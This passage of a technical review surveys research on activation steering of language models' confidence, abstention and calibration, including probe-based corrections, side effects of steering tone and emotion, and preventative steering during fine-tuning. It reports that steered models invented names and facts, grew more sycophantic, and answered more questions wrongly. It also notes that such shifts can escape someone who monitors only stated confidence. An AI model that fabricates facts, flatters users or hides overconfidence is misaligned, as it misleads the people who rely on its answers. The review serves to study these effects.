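|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest low-confidence | 20 | 14 | 66 | 59.2% |
| None | 42 | 31 | 27 | 57.1% |
| Strongest high-confidence | 50 | 43 | 7 | 53.7% |

The unsteered row covers all 1,000 questions in the study. Unsteered Gemma abstained slightly more often on the 500 test questions (28 to 29%). The paper reports an unsteered accuracy of 60.5%, but its counts of right and wrong answers give 57.1%.

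Gemma gave 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones under the strongest high-confidence steering than under the strongest low-confidence steering. Compared with no steering, high-confidence steering added about 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so roughly 40% of the additional answers were right. That is better than the 25% expected from random guessing but well below the 57% accuracy of the answers Gemma gave without steering.

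Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, the steering would raise the score from 42 to 50. If a wrong answer instead loses more than about 0.7 points, the steering lowers the total.

The extra right answers did not require new knowledge. When Gemma had to choose among the four real options, it got 55.1% of the questions right without steering, more than it did under the strongest high-confidence steering. The activations at the steered position contained little information about correctness. A probe trained on them, using the four-option questions, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59.

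Abstaining did little to improve Gemma's accuracy. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, Gemma's answers were 53.7% accurate, no better than the forced-choice figure of 55.1%, when it had to answer every question. Even before steering, abstaining raised accuracy by only two points. Low-confidence steering added two more points, but Gemma then gave less than half as many right answers. Suppressing abstention could do more damage than it did in Gemma if a model abstained mainly on questions it would get wrong, because most of the added answers would be errors.

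### More confident, or more willing to answer?

Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate a rise in confidence from a lower threshold for answering. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate variables.

One variable was the shift in confidence from abstaining to the best real option:

$$M_1 = \Delta \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - \Delta C_5$$

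The other, $M_2$, was the change in the decision rule. To estimate it, they fitted two curves, with and without steering, for the chance of abstaining at each level of confidence in the best real option. The difference between the curves shows how much more or less often Gemma abstained at the same confidence. They then predicted abstention from the steering strength $X$ and both variables:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{abstain}) = c'X + b_1 M_1 + b_2 M_2$$

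In this analysis, 67% of the steering effect passed through shifted confidence and 26% through the changed decision rule. Controlling for question difficulty raised the first figure to about 71%. Steering also had a remaining direct effect, equal to 39% of the total. These figures sum to more than 100% because effects in a logistic regression do not add up exactly, so they are better read as a ranking than as shares.

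The size of the shift fits Gemma's behaviour. Without steering, confidence averaged 37% for the best real option and 25% for abstaining, a gap of 12 points. Each unit of steering strength moved the gap by about 11 points. At a strength of 2, steering toward low confidence would therefore put abstaining about 10 points ahead on average, and steering toward high confidence would put the best real option more than 30 points ahead.

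However, the analysis cannot establish that Gemma became surer of its answers. The model always gave the most probable option, so it abstained whenever option 5 was more probable than every real option. If $G_0$ is the gap on a question before steering, Gemma abstains after steering when

$$G_0 + M_1 < 0$$

The shift in confidence is therefore almost the same as the decision it is supposed to explain, so a large part of steering's effect was bound to pass through it. The estimate of the decision rule has a similar problem, because at a given confidence in the best real option, Gemma's choice depends on the probability of option 5, which steering also changed.

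The vector came from the same gap, so it may partly be a direction for avoiding option 5. Adding it on the four-option questions would be a clearer test, because any rise in confidence there could not come from abstaining less. Adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects, which rules out general disruption as the whole explanation, since disruption would probably have changed abstention in the same direction both times. But Kumaran and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same size, which would show how much of the effect is specific to this direction.

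They also did not design the study to measure calibration after steering, and it is hard to predict whether steering would improve or worsen it. Before steering, Gemma's corrected confidence in the best real option averaged 37%, including on questions where it abstained, while 57% of the answers it gave were right. A modest rise might have brought the corrected figures closer to accuracy, but Gemma's raw probabilities were already much too high, so raising them would probably have made their calibration worse.

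Steering does clearer damage to abstention as a signal of confidence. With steering, Gemma answers 93 of every 100 questions instead of 73, and a smaller share of its answers are right, so a user can infer less from the fact that it answered. A prompt can also greatly change the share of questions a model answers. In another part of the study, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases, however, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

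### Raising the stated confidence of a finished answer

Steering changes Gemma's stated confidence only if it is applied after the answer. Kumaran and colleagues used trivia questions to study how Gemma computes this confidence. They built a vector from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance", again using only correct answers, and added it at different positions in the prompt that asked for a rating.

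Steering toward high confidence at the line break just after the answer raised the rating, and steering toward low confidence lowered it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the last token of the prompt, just before the rating, but the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. This order fits the paper's account, in which Gemma stores an evaluation at the line break and retrieves it later. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

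Moving activations between questions gave similar results. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. In another experiment, they blocked the last token of a short prompt from accessing the question and answer. This changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its access to the line break changed the rating in about 21%. Gemma's rating therefore seems to depend mostly on the stored evaluation, not on a new evaluation of the answer.

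Models that reason before answering may spread information about their confidence across more positions. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, replacing the line-break activations with an average did not disrupt the confidence rating, probably because the reasoning text contained the same information. Steering at a single position might therefore have less effect on such a model, though the researchers did not report trying it.

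Because the prompt already contained the answer, steering could change the confidence rating but not the accuracy. Raising the ratings therefore makes an overconfident model's calibration worse, but it can improve an underconfident model's. Before steering, Gemma's ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, but Kumaran and colleagues did not measure either afterwards. The scale has only ten categories, so steering strongly toward high confidence would probably lower the AUROC by moving many answers into the top category.

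One possible objection is that steering puts the network into a state it would never reach on its own. Kumaran and colleagues reply that the steered activations stay within the normal range, but their figures support this at a strength of 2 and not at 5. The cosine similarity to the original activations was 0.999 at a strength of 2 and between 0.992 and 0.994 at 5, while 90% of the ordinary variation between questions falls between 0.998 and 1.000. However, equally large changes at the next token did not affect the rating, so an unusual state alone cannot explain the effect.

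Where steering is applied may therefore determine which confidence signal changes. Steering just before the answer changed abstention in one study but had no effect on stated confidence in the other. An intervention might make a model answer many more questions without changing its stated confidence, and someone who monitored only stated confidence would miss the change. However, the two studies used different prompts and questions, and neither measured both signals under the same steering.

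### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asks whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness at all. Eight models, including four reasoning models, answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or abstain. Kumaran compared how well the ratings predicted this choice with how well they predicted whether the answer was right:

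$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the difference averaged 0.16 in favour of the choice. It was close to zero for token-probability confidence. In the four models that did not reason first (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B), token probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than ratings in words did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

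This seems to conflict with the finding by Ghosh and colleagues that models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their willingness to answer. But the confidence ratings in that study were nearly always high, so they varied too little to predict much. The models also decided whether to answer under an explicit scoring rule, while Kumaran's models had no stated payoffs.

A positive difference doesn't prove that the ratings measure something other than correctness. If a model abstains whenever its rating is below a cut-off, the rating will predict abstention perfectly, even if it is the model's best estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token-probability confidence could explain. In the four non-reasoning models, what remained of the ratings in words still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49).

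Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit. The model could also produce this result by using one noisy estimate of correctness for both the rating and the decision, because the noise would affect both. In either case, part of what makes a rating high is unrelated to accuracy, and raising that part would make the model more willing to commit to wrong answers as well as right ones.

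The activations of Gemma 4 31B show a similar imbalance. Immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only about 0.66.

Kumaran then tested whether a direction specific to stated confidence could change the decision. One vector came from the 100 answers with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest, and another from answers with high and low token-probability confidence. The two overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48, so Kumaran subtracted the shared part:

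$$v_{\text{stated only}} = v_{\text{stated}} - (v_{\text{stated}} \cdot \hat v_{\text{token}})\,\hat v_{\text{token}}$$

Here $\hat v_{\text{token}}$ is the token-probability vector scaled to length 1. Kumaran added the result at the end of the prompt for the later decision, at 12% of the size of the activations. Kumaran chose this strength, twice the maximum in the first abstention experiment, because it was the smallest setting with a reliable effect.

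On 200 test questions, low-confidence steering made Gemma 4 abstain more often, while high-confidence steering reduced abstention by less. The model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering, which left little room for a reduction. A vector specific to token-probability confidence also changed abstention, so the decision seems to depend on both kinds of confidence. The answers were already fixed, so steering changed only whether Gemma 4 committed to them or abstained. Kumaran did not measure whether the additional answers it committed to under high-confidence steering were correct.

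## Steering used to correct overconfidence

A vector that raises a model's confidence should lower it when subtracted, and most of the models in the previous sections were already overconfident before steering. Steering can therefore improve calibration as well as damage it. Several studies from 2026 have tried using it to correct overconfidence, mostly on open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some steer every answer by the same amount, while others use a probe to set the amount for each answer.

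### Damping the parts that inflate stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that make stated confidence too high. Each model answered a question, then gave a numerical confidence rating in reply to a second prompt. The researchers kept the wrong answers, replaced each one in the prompt with the correct answer, and selected the cases where this lowered the rating. They traced the difference in ratings to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, which act at the last token before the rating.

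For each of the ten most influential components, they averaged the difference between its output after the model's own wrong answer and its output after the substitute. This gave a vector $v$ for each component. While the model produced its rating, they changed the component's output $h$ to

$$\hat h = h - \alpha v$$

with a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The model had already answered, so its accuracy could not change.

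On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short factual questions, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. The method also worked on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, where ECE fell from 0.647 to 0.068. The best strength was usually 0.5 or 0.6, and pushing harder often made calibration worse again. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on NQOpen, a set of questions that people had typed into Google:

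| Strength | None | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.551 | 0.295 | 0.201 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.201 |
| Brier score | 0.485 | 0.244 | 0.191 | 0.169 | 0.159 | 0.174 | 0.204 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong steering disrupts useful parts of the confidence computation, or that an average direction fits individual answers imperfectly. A simpler explanation for the ECE figures is that steering steadily lowers average confidence, which matches accuracy at a strength of about 0.6 and falls below it at higher strengths. This would explain why ECE is almost the same at equal distances on either side of 0.6. The Brier score is slightly worse at a strength of 0.8 (0.204) than at 0.4 (0.191), so some information may also have been lost.

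### Did Llama become informative or just unsure?

An ECE of 0.020 is excellent, but a model that is equally unsure of every answer, like Model C in the first section, can achieve it too. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether the steered model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Their Brier scores give a partial answer.

When the steering strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, Llama's ECE on PopQA fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but its Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. Accuracy was the same at both strengths, so in Murphy's decomposition the change must come from reliability or resolution. Reliability almost certainly improved, since the ECE fell by two thirds. Resolution must therefore have dropped, by roughly 0.02, which means the ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

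How much information the steered ratings retained depends on Llama's accuracy. If Llama gets 20% of the questions right, a constant forecast scores 0.160, almost the same as the steered ratings. At 25% accuracy, a constant forecast scores 0.188, and the steered ratings would still have a resolution of nearly 0.03. Accuracy cannot have been much below 20%, because resolution would then be negative. At the strength with the lowest ECE, Llama's ratings were therefore at best modestly informative, and Llama may have been almost equally unsure of every answer. The weaker setting of 0.5 has a worse ECE but is better for finding errors.

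The researchers also tried mean ablation, which completely overwrites the components' outputs and so removes any information they contained about the particular answer. On PopQA, this gave Llama an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161, nearly identical to the results of steering at 0.6. The paper's reliability curves, which plot accuracy against confidence, also move close to the diagonal after steering. But such a curve can look good even if nearly all the answers have about the same confidence.

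The MMLU results can be judged without guessing the models' accuracy, because a model that always states 50% has a Brier score of exactly 0.25 however many questions it gets right. At its best strength, steering improved Qwen's score from 0.310 to 0.263, which is still worse than always stating 50%, and Llama's from 0.265 to 0.242, which is only slightly better.

A control experiment on Qwen gives a reason to expect this pattern. Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answers with several kinds of substitute. Confidence, measured on the scale of the model's output scores, fell by 8.5 when the substitute was the correct answer and by 7.7 when it was a plausible wrong one. They traced both drops to the same ten components, which seem to respond to whether the model chose the answer and hardly at all to whether it is true. Subtracting such a signal lowers confidence in right and wrong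 answers alike. The signal resembles the bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found toward answers presented as the model's own.

Ordinary recalibration can do the same job without touching the network. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's ratings into probabilities of being right. Zhao and colleagues fitted one on half of the questions and tested it on the other half:

| Model and questions | ECE before | Platt scaling | Best steering |
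|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.103 |

Platt scaling beat steering in every comparison, even though the steering results use whichever strength did best on the same questions used for scoring. Adjusting confidence with a rising curve, as Platt scaling does, also leaves AUROC unchanged, whereas steering can reduce it. Zhao and colleagues say they were not trying to beat such methods. They treat the drop in ECE mainly as evidence that they had found the right components, and the experiment is convincing for that purpose.

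### Steering toward a probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar set the steering strength separately for each question. They started from the observation that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly orthogonal. Because that alone is weak evidence that the model represents the two separately, they also removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence. A probe for accuracy kept 72 to 96% of its explanatory power, so most of the information it uses lies outside those ten directions. Steering along the confidence direction does not use this information, so the probe has to supply it.

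To build the steering vector, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence on each question under 11 prompts, ranging from very cautious to confident. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for low ratings from the average for high ratings, then averaged these differences over all questions. Taking the differences within each question prevents the vector from encoding difficulty or topic.

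The correction then raises underconfident ratings and lowers overconfident ones in two stages. First, a probe uses the activations at the end of the question to estimate how often the model would get it right. Second, a lookup curve converts this estimate into a steering strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, average confidence on MATH problems was 45% without steering, 37% at a strength of −0.25 and 71% at 0.5. A problem with an estimated 37% chance of success therefore gets a strength of about −0.25, and one with an estimated 71% chance gets 0.5.

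The researchers compared the average of 50 steered ratings of each question with the share of 50 separate attempts that succeeded. Averaging over attempts makes their squared errors much lower than ordinary Brier scores. The third column below, calculated from their figures, gives a lower bound on the squared error after any uniform shift in the ratings, because subtracting the same amount from every rating can reduce the squared error by at most the square of the ECE.

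| Model | ECE: before / after | Squared error before | Floor for a uniform shift | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 / 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 / 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 / 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.035 |

In Llama and Mistral, varying the steering strength improved the ratings in a way that no uniform shift could have. In Qwen the advantage is negligible, and a uniform shift might have done nearly as well. There is no AUROC here either, but the squared errors show that in at least two of the models, the ratings came to follow real differences between questions.

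The model rated its confidence on each question, not on a particular answer, in a separate pass where the prompt told it not to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar separated the two tasks because, when the model did both in the same response, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy diverged sharply. Their cosine similarity was as low as −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 when the model only gave a rating. Steering during the combined task also made the solutions less accurate. Separate passes avoid this loss of accuracy, but correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem get the same rating.

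A developer who has the probe could skip the steering and show users the probe's estimate. The steered rating is that same estimate passed through the network, which can only add noise. The paper does not report how well the probe would have scored by itself.

### Acting only on suspicious answers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, wanted to lower confidence in wrong answers without changing it in right ones. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct maths problems and had it write its reasoning, its answer and then "yes" or "no" to say whether it was confident. It wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time. They scored its confidence as the probability of "yes" relative to "no" at that point.

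Between the answer and the "yes" or "no" come a few fixed tokens that name the field. The researchers intervened there because Kumaran and colleagues had found that a model stores its evaluation just after the answer. At layer 18, a probe estimates the chance $s$ that a confident answer is wrong. If $s$ is below 0.5, nothing happens. Otherwise, the method rescales the output $z$ of each attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier tokens) in layers 19 to 22:

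$$z' = \bigl(1 + (g-1)\,s\bigr)\,z$$

Each of the 128 heads has its own scaling factor $g$, which starts at 1 and so has no effect before training. Training adjusts the factors to turn "yes" into "no" after wrong answers, with a penalty if confidence drops too far after right ones. Strictly speaking, this is not steering, because it scales activations instead of adding a vector to them.

The researchers trained the probe and the factors on 5,000 problems and tested them on another 5,000. They tried the last token before the "yes" or "no", then the five tokens before that:

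| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers turned to "no" | Right answers turned to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Last token | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Five earlier tokens | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |

The percentages cover only answers that the model had originally marked "yes". AUROC improved along with ECE, so steering made the model's confidence more informative and didn't just rescale it. Qwen got a little over three quarters of the problems right, judging by its ECE and its near-constant "yes". At that accuracy, for every 100 problems, the five-token version would mark about 14 wrong answers and 4 right ones as doubtful, and leave about 8 wrong answers marked as confident. The last-token version would leave only about 4 wrong answers marked as confident, but would mark 8 right ones as doubtful. Which version is better depends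 on how much work it takes to check an answer.

The effect depends heavily on where the method is applied. When it was applied only at the third of the five earlier tokens, it lowered AUROC to 0.382, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. A developer who looked only at ECE or at the visible answers would have seen almost no effect, because ECE rose only from 0.219 to 0.227 and none of the wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no".

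The method worked less well on Gemma3-4B. Steering at the last token lowered ECE from 0.263 to 0.169 and raised AUROC from 0.768 to 0.817, but also removed 11.6% of the justified "yes" ratings. Steering at the five earlier tokens corrected only 9.5% of the confident errors. The probe had also been weaker in Gemma, so the method had less signal to use.

As a comparison, Li and colleagues added one fixed vector to every response, in the direction from confident wrong answers to doubtful wrong ones. This corrected only 0.1% of Qwen's confident errors. The result is weak evidence against uniform steering, because Zhao and colleagues changed confidence substantially with fixed vectors. Qwen also rarely wrote "no", so there were few examples for building the vector. A more useful comparison would apply the trained factors to every answer, whatever the probe's estimate. Another would leave the network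 unchanged and replace "yes" with "no" whenever the probe's score passed 0.5.

### Correcting the probabilities of the options

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, apply a question-by-question correction to token probabilities. The method works on multiple-choice questions. A small network reads the activations for each option $j$ and predicts how far the model's probability $p_j$ is from the truth:

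$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If the model gives the right option 30%, its error is +0.7, and if it gives a wrong option 60%, the error is −0.6. CORAL adds the predicted errors to the probabilities, sets any negative results to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The paper calls this steering, but the activations stay as they were and only the output changes.

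Because the correction differs between options, it can change the model's answer as well as its confidence. On 2,800 MMLU questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2% and its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.033. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 54.0% and its ECE fell from 0.221 to 0.062. On RACE, a reading test, the three models' accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points. But the small network had trained on 5,000 RACE questions with their answers, so part of the gain may come from learning the task.

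Tests on unfamiliar question sets are better evidence that CORAL uses a signal that generalises. Without further training, it raised Mistral's accuracy on science questions from ARC-Challenge from 61.9% to 73.5% and lowered ECE from 0.086 to 0.037. On multiple-choice maths, ECE fell from 0.202 to 0.032 while accuracy barely changed (44.9% to 45.7%), so better answers cannot explain that improvement in calibration.

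### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

Ideally, a developer could find one internal feature that represents justified confidence and turn it up or down. Researchers often look for such features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of learned features. Training penalises the network for using many features at once, which is meant to make each feature represent a single recognisable concept.

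Miao and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence by steering and found no useful effect. They picked 300 features that were often active or correlated with the errors that CORAL predicts, and removed them one at a time, which changed ECE by about 0.0001 on average. Steering with the 128 features that had looked most helpful made results slightly worse, lowering accuracy by 0.12 points and raising ECE by 0.0014. They conclude that information about correctness is spread thinly over many features, and that only a trained probe can combine it.

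That may be right, but CORAL and the feature experiments differ in more than one way. CORAL uses a network trained on graded answers to calculate a new correction for every option of every question, while the feature experiments changed the activations by a general rule. The feature experiments could therefore also have failed because they lacked a suitable correction for each question.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, reports a more worrying result on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. One feature distinguished people and things the model knew about from those it did not, with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary probe scored 0.887, which is about the same given the uncertainty in both figures. Steering with the feature did not change when the model declined to answer.

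Removing 200 features at once had an effect four to eight standard deviations beyond that of removing 200 random ones, which counts as a success by the usual test. But the intervention also made the model invent more. When Vicentino had another model grade the answers, wrong answers about familiar subjects had risen from 62% to 77%, and right ones had fallen from 8% to zero. A comparison with random features can show that an effect is specific to the chosen features, but not that it is an improvement.

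### Why the correction has to vary

Steering every answer by the same amount can correct confidence ratings that are too high throughout, but it lowers the ratings of right and wrong answers alike. At best, the ratings stay in the same order, and strong steering can bring them so close together that the order is hard to recover.

Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many right answers a uniform push toward "no" would also switch. Before the intervention, Qwen's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.665. If the model's preference for "yes" over "no" is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong answers, a uniform push strong enough to switch 63% of the wrong answers to "no" would also switch about 40% of the right ones. The probe-gated method switched 5% of the right ones.

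The extra selectivity comes from the probe, so a conditional correction is only as good as its probe. All three conditional methods were trained on questions with known answers, and none has been shown to work on long, open-ended responses, where correctness is harder to define. With a good probe, changing the model's internal state is also optional. It is most useful when people will read the model's own words without a separate score.

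## Changes to tone, emotion or character that alter expressed doubt

Developers often change a model for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as making it friendlier, briefer or better informed, and any change in how sure it sounds is a side effect. The vectors in the previous two sections mostly came from the model's own confidence, but the interventions in this section target traits such as thoroughness, joy and warmth, or teach the model recent facts.

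A model that hedges less (expresses doubt less often) or makes more errors is not necessarily worse calibrated. Calibration worsens only if confidence and accuracy move further apart. If a model stops writing "I think" before answers that are nearly always right, its calibration improves. A model that makes more errors can stay calibrated if its confidence falls by the same amount. None of the studies below measured calibration, so every conclusion about it here is an inference from hedging or errors.

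### Sixty-seven behaviours, steered one at a time

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for side effects across 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. One behaviour was disclosure of uncertainty, defined as explicitly communicating a confidence level, gaps in knowledge or sources of doubt. They built a vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. Roughly 50 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers ran each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every response for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

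Steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points from one end of the steering range to the other. Steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this check covered six conditions. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. Steering that made answers more elaborate tended to add examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions together, and steering toward terseness removed them.

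The clearest result on expressed doubt comes from Gemma 3 4B, where steering toward thoroughness raised disclosure of uncertainty, while steering toward disclosure lowered thoroughness. The researchers fitted one straight line across negative and positive steering strengths, so the first result also means that steering away from thoroughness lowered disclosure. A developer who steers a model toward shorter, less exhaustive answers could therefore remove expressions of doubt unintentionally.

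The paper shows the effects on disclosure only as colours in a heat map, but its other numbers help limit the range of their likely sizes. The list of the strongest side effects in Gemma 3 4B stops at 0.89 points and does not include disclosure, so probably no vector changed disclosure by more than that. The experiment usually could not detect changes below about 0.1 points. When two behaviours affected each other in opposite directions, the effects were typically a little smaller than the median, which suggests about 0.2 points for thoroughness and disclosure.

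Ong and colleagues don't explain this particular asymmetry. A thorough answer covers more ground, which may include what nobody knows, while an answer full of caveats may have less content. Their method for forecasting side effects does show how such a pair can arise. It predicts the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ as

$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\; r_j \rangle$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector for $i$, $W$ estimates how a change at the steered layer carries through to a later layer, and $r_j$ is a probe that detects $j$ at that later layer. The direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that a probe uses to detect it, so swapping $i$ and $j$ can change the result.

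For example, suppose there were only two dimensions. After passing through $W$, the thoroughness vector is (1, 0) and the disclosure vector is (0, 1). The probes are (0.9, −0.3) for thoroughness and (0.4, 0.9) for disclosure. Each vector then raises its own behaviour by 0.9. The thoroughness vector also raises disclosure by 0.4, but the disclosure vector lowers thoroughness by 0.3.

Researchers often check for side effects using the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This measure is the same in both directions, but among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity must get one of the two signs wrong in each of those pairs. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecasting method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.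 Cosine similarity did almost as well on this test (66% to 75%), though it was generally worse at ranking the effects.

These scores measure only hedging, because the judge rated whether a response expressed doubt, not whether the doubt was justified. Many of the prompts, such as a request for a scene about an astronaut, have no right answer. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. One of the researchers rated responses for 15 of the behaviours, and the judge's ordering agreed well with the researcher's on only four, which did not include disclosure of uncertainty.

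### Teaching a model new facts

Training on new information could also make a model more willing to assert things it doesn't know. The model initially gives a low probability both to true facts it has never seen and to invented ones. Training it to state new facts could therefore teach it only those facts, or it could make the model more willing to state unfamiliar things in general.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a test of this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers had another model write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and rephrase each one as 20 short conversations, then fine-tuned Qwen on them. To measure hallucination (made-up content), they asked 20 separate questions ten times each, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses from 0 to 100.

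They compared two ways of using a vector for hallucination. One was to steer the model away from hallucination whenever it ran after training. The other, *preventative steering*, adds the vector toward hallucination during training and removes it afterwards. The idea is that because the vector already pushes the model toward making things up, training is less likely to change the model's parameters to produce the same effect.

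| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Right on the new facts | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% | about 20 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | above 20 |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% | about 20 |
| Fine-tuning, then steering while running | 37% | about 20 |

Learning the facts made the model invent more elsewhere, and both kinds of steering reversed this. Preventative steering had smaller side effects and left accuracy on MMLU intact, while steering the finished model lowered it. But the researchers are generous in calling the side effects minor, since the share of new facts that the model got wrong tripled from 7% to 21%. They don't report whether it admitted ignorance or made up an answer in these cases. The drop to 37% is also ambiguous, because the steered model may have lost access to the facts or become reluctant to state them.

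A second experiment suggests that fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The same model didn't hallucinate more after training on ordinary medical answers or on answers it had written itself. When the researchers added preventative steering to this harmless training, the hallucination score fell from its starting level to nearly zero. This may not be an improvement, because a model can lower its score by declining questions it could have answered. MMLU probably wouldn't detect this because it is multiple-choice.

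The hallucination score is closer to an error rate than to a measure of calibration. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen could recall most of the 1,000 facts, so higher confidence about them was justified. If the same readiness to answer spread to subjects it had learned nothing more about, its calibration on those subjects probably got worse. The researchers did not measure its confidence on the facts or on the other subjects.

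### Steering toward emotions

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, found that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward joy or anger made it less likely to correct false premises in users' questions. Steering toward personality traits most notably affected other areas, such as stereotyping, toxicity and privacy.

In one of the paper's examples, the question wrongly assumed that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak had developed Google. The unsteered model corrected this and named Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The angry version also rejected the premise, but it named one founder as "Larry Mullen" and refused to name the other, calling him an idiot. When asked about Apple's supposed invention of the first smartphone, the joyful version credited a "Motorola DynaMichie", which doesn't exist. Both steered versions stated made-up names as fact, where a better-calibrated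 model would have expressed doubt.

Joy and anger are very different emotions, yet both reduced corrections, so steering may simply have disrupted the model. Stronger steering made the text worse. One of the better settings for producing emotion in this model lowered the average coherence score from 4.7 to 3.9 out of 5. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors to rule out disruption as the cause. They also warn that the language models they used as judges sometimes misread emotional answers. One joyful answer tried to correct a misconception about the fall of the Berlin Wall, but dwelt so long on the happy events afterwards that the judge marked it as a failure.

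In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran similar experiments on a much larger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They calculated each emotion's vector by taking the average activation over its stories and subtracting the average over all the emotions. Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. The increase in sycophancy doesn't necessarily mean the model became more confident in its answers.

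Sofroniew and colleagues checked which tokens each vector raised or lowered by passing it through the last step of the network, which converts activations into token scores. The five tokens that the "loving" vector lowered most included "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly", so a loving tone might remove expressions of doubt. The vectors may instead be suppressing a distrustful tone rather than the model's doubts about its own answers, because these words often convey suspicion of other people's claims, and the "inspired" vector lowered "presumably" along with "surveillance" and what looks like the beginning of "paranoid". The researchers did not count hedges in the steered text.

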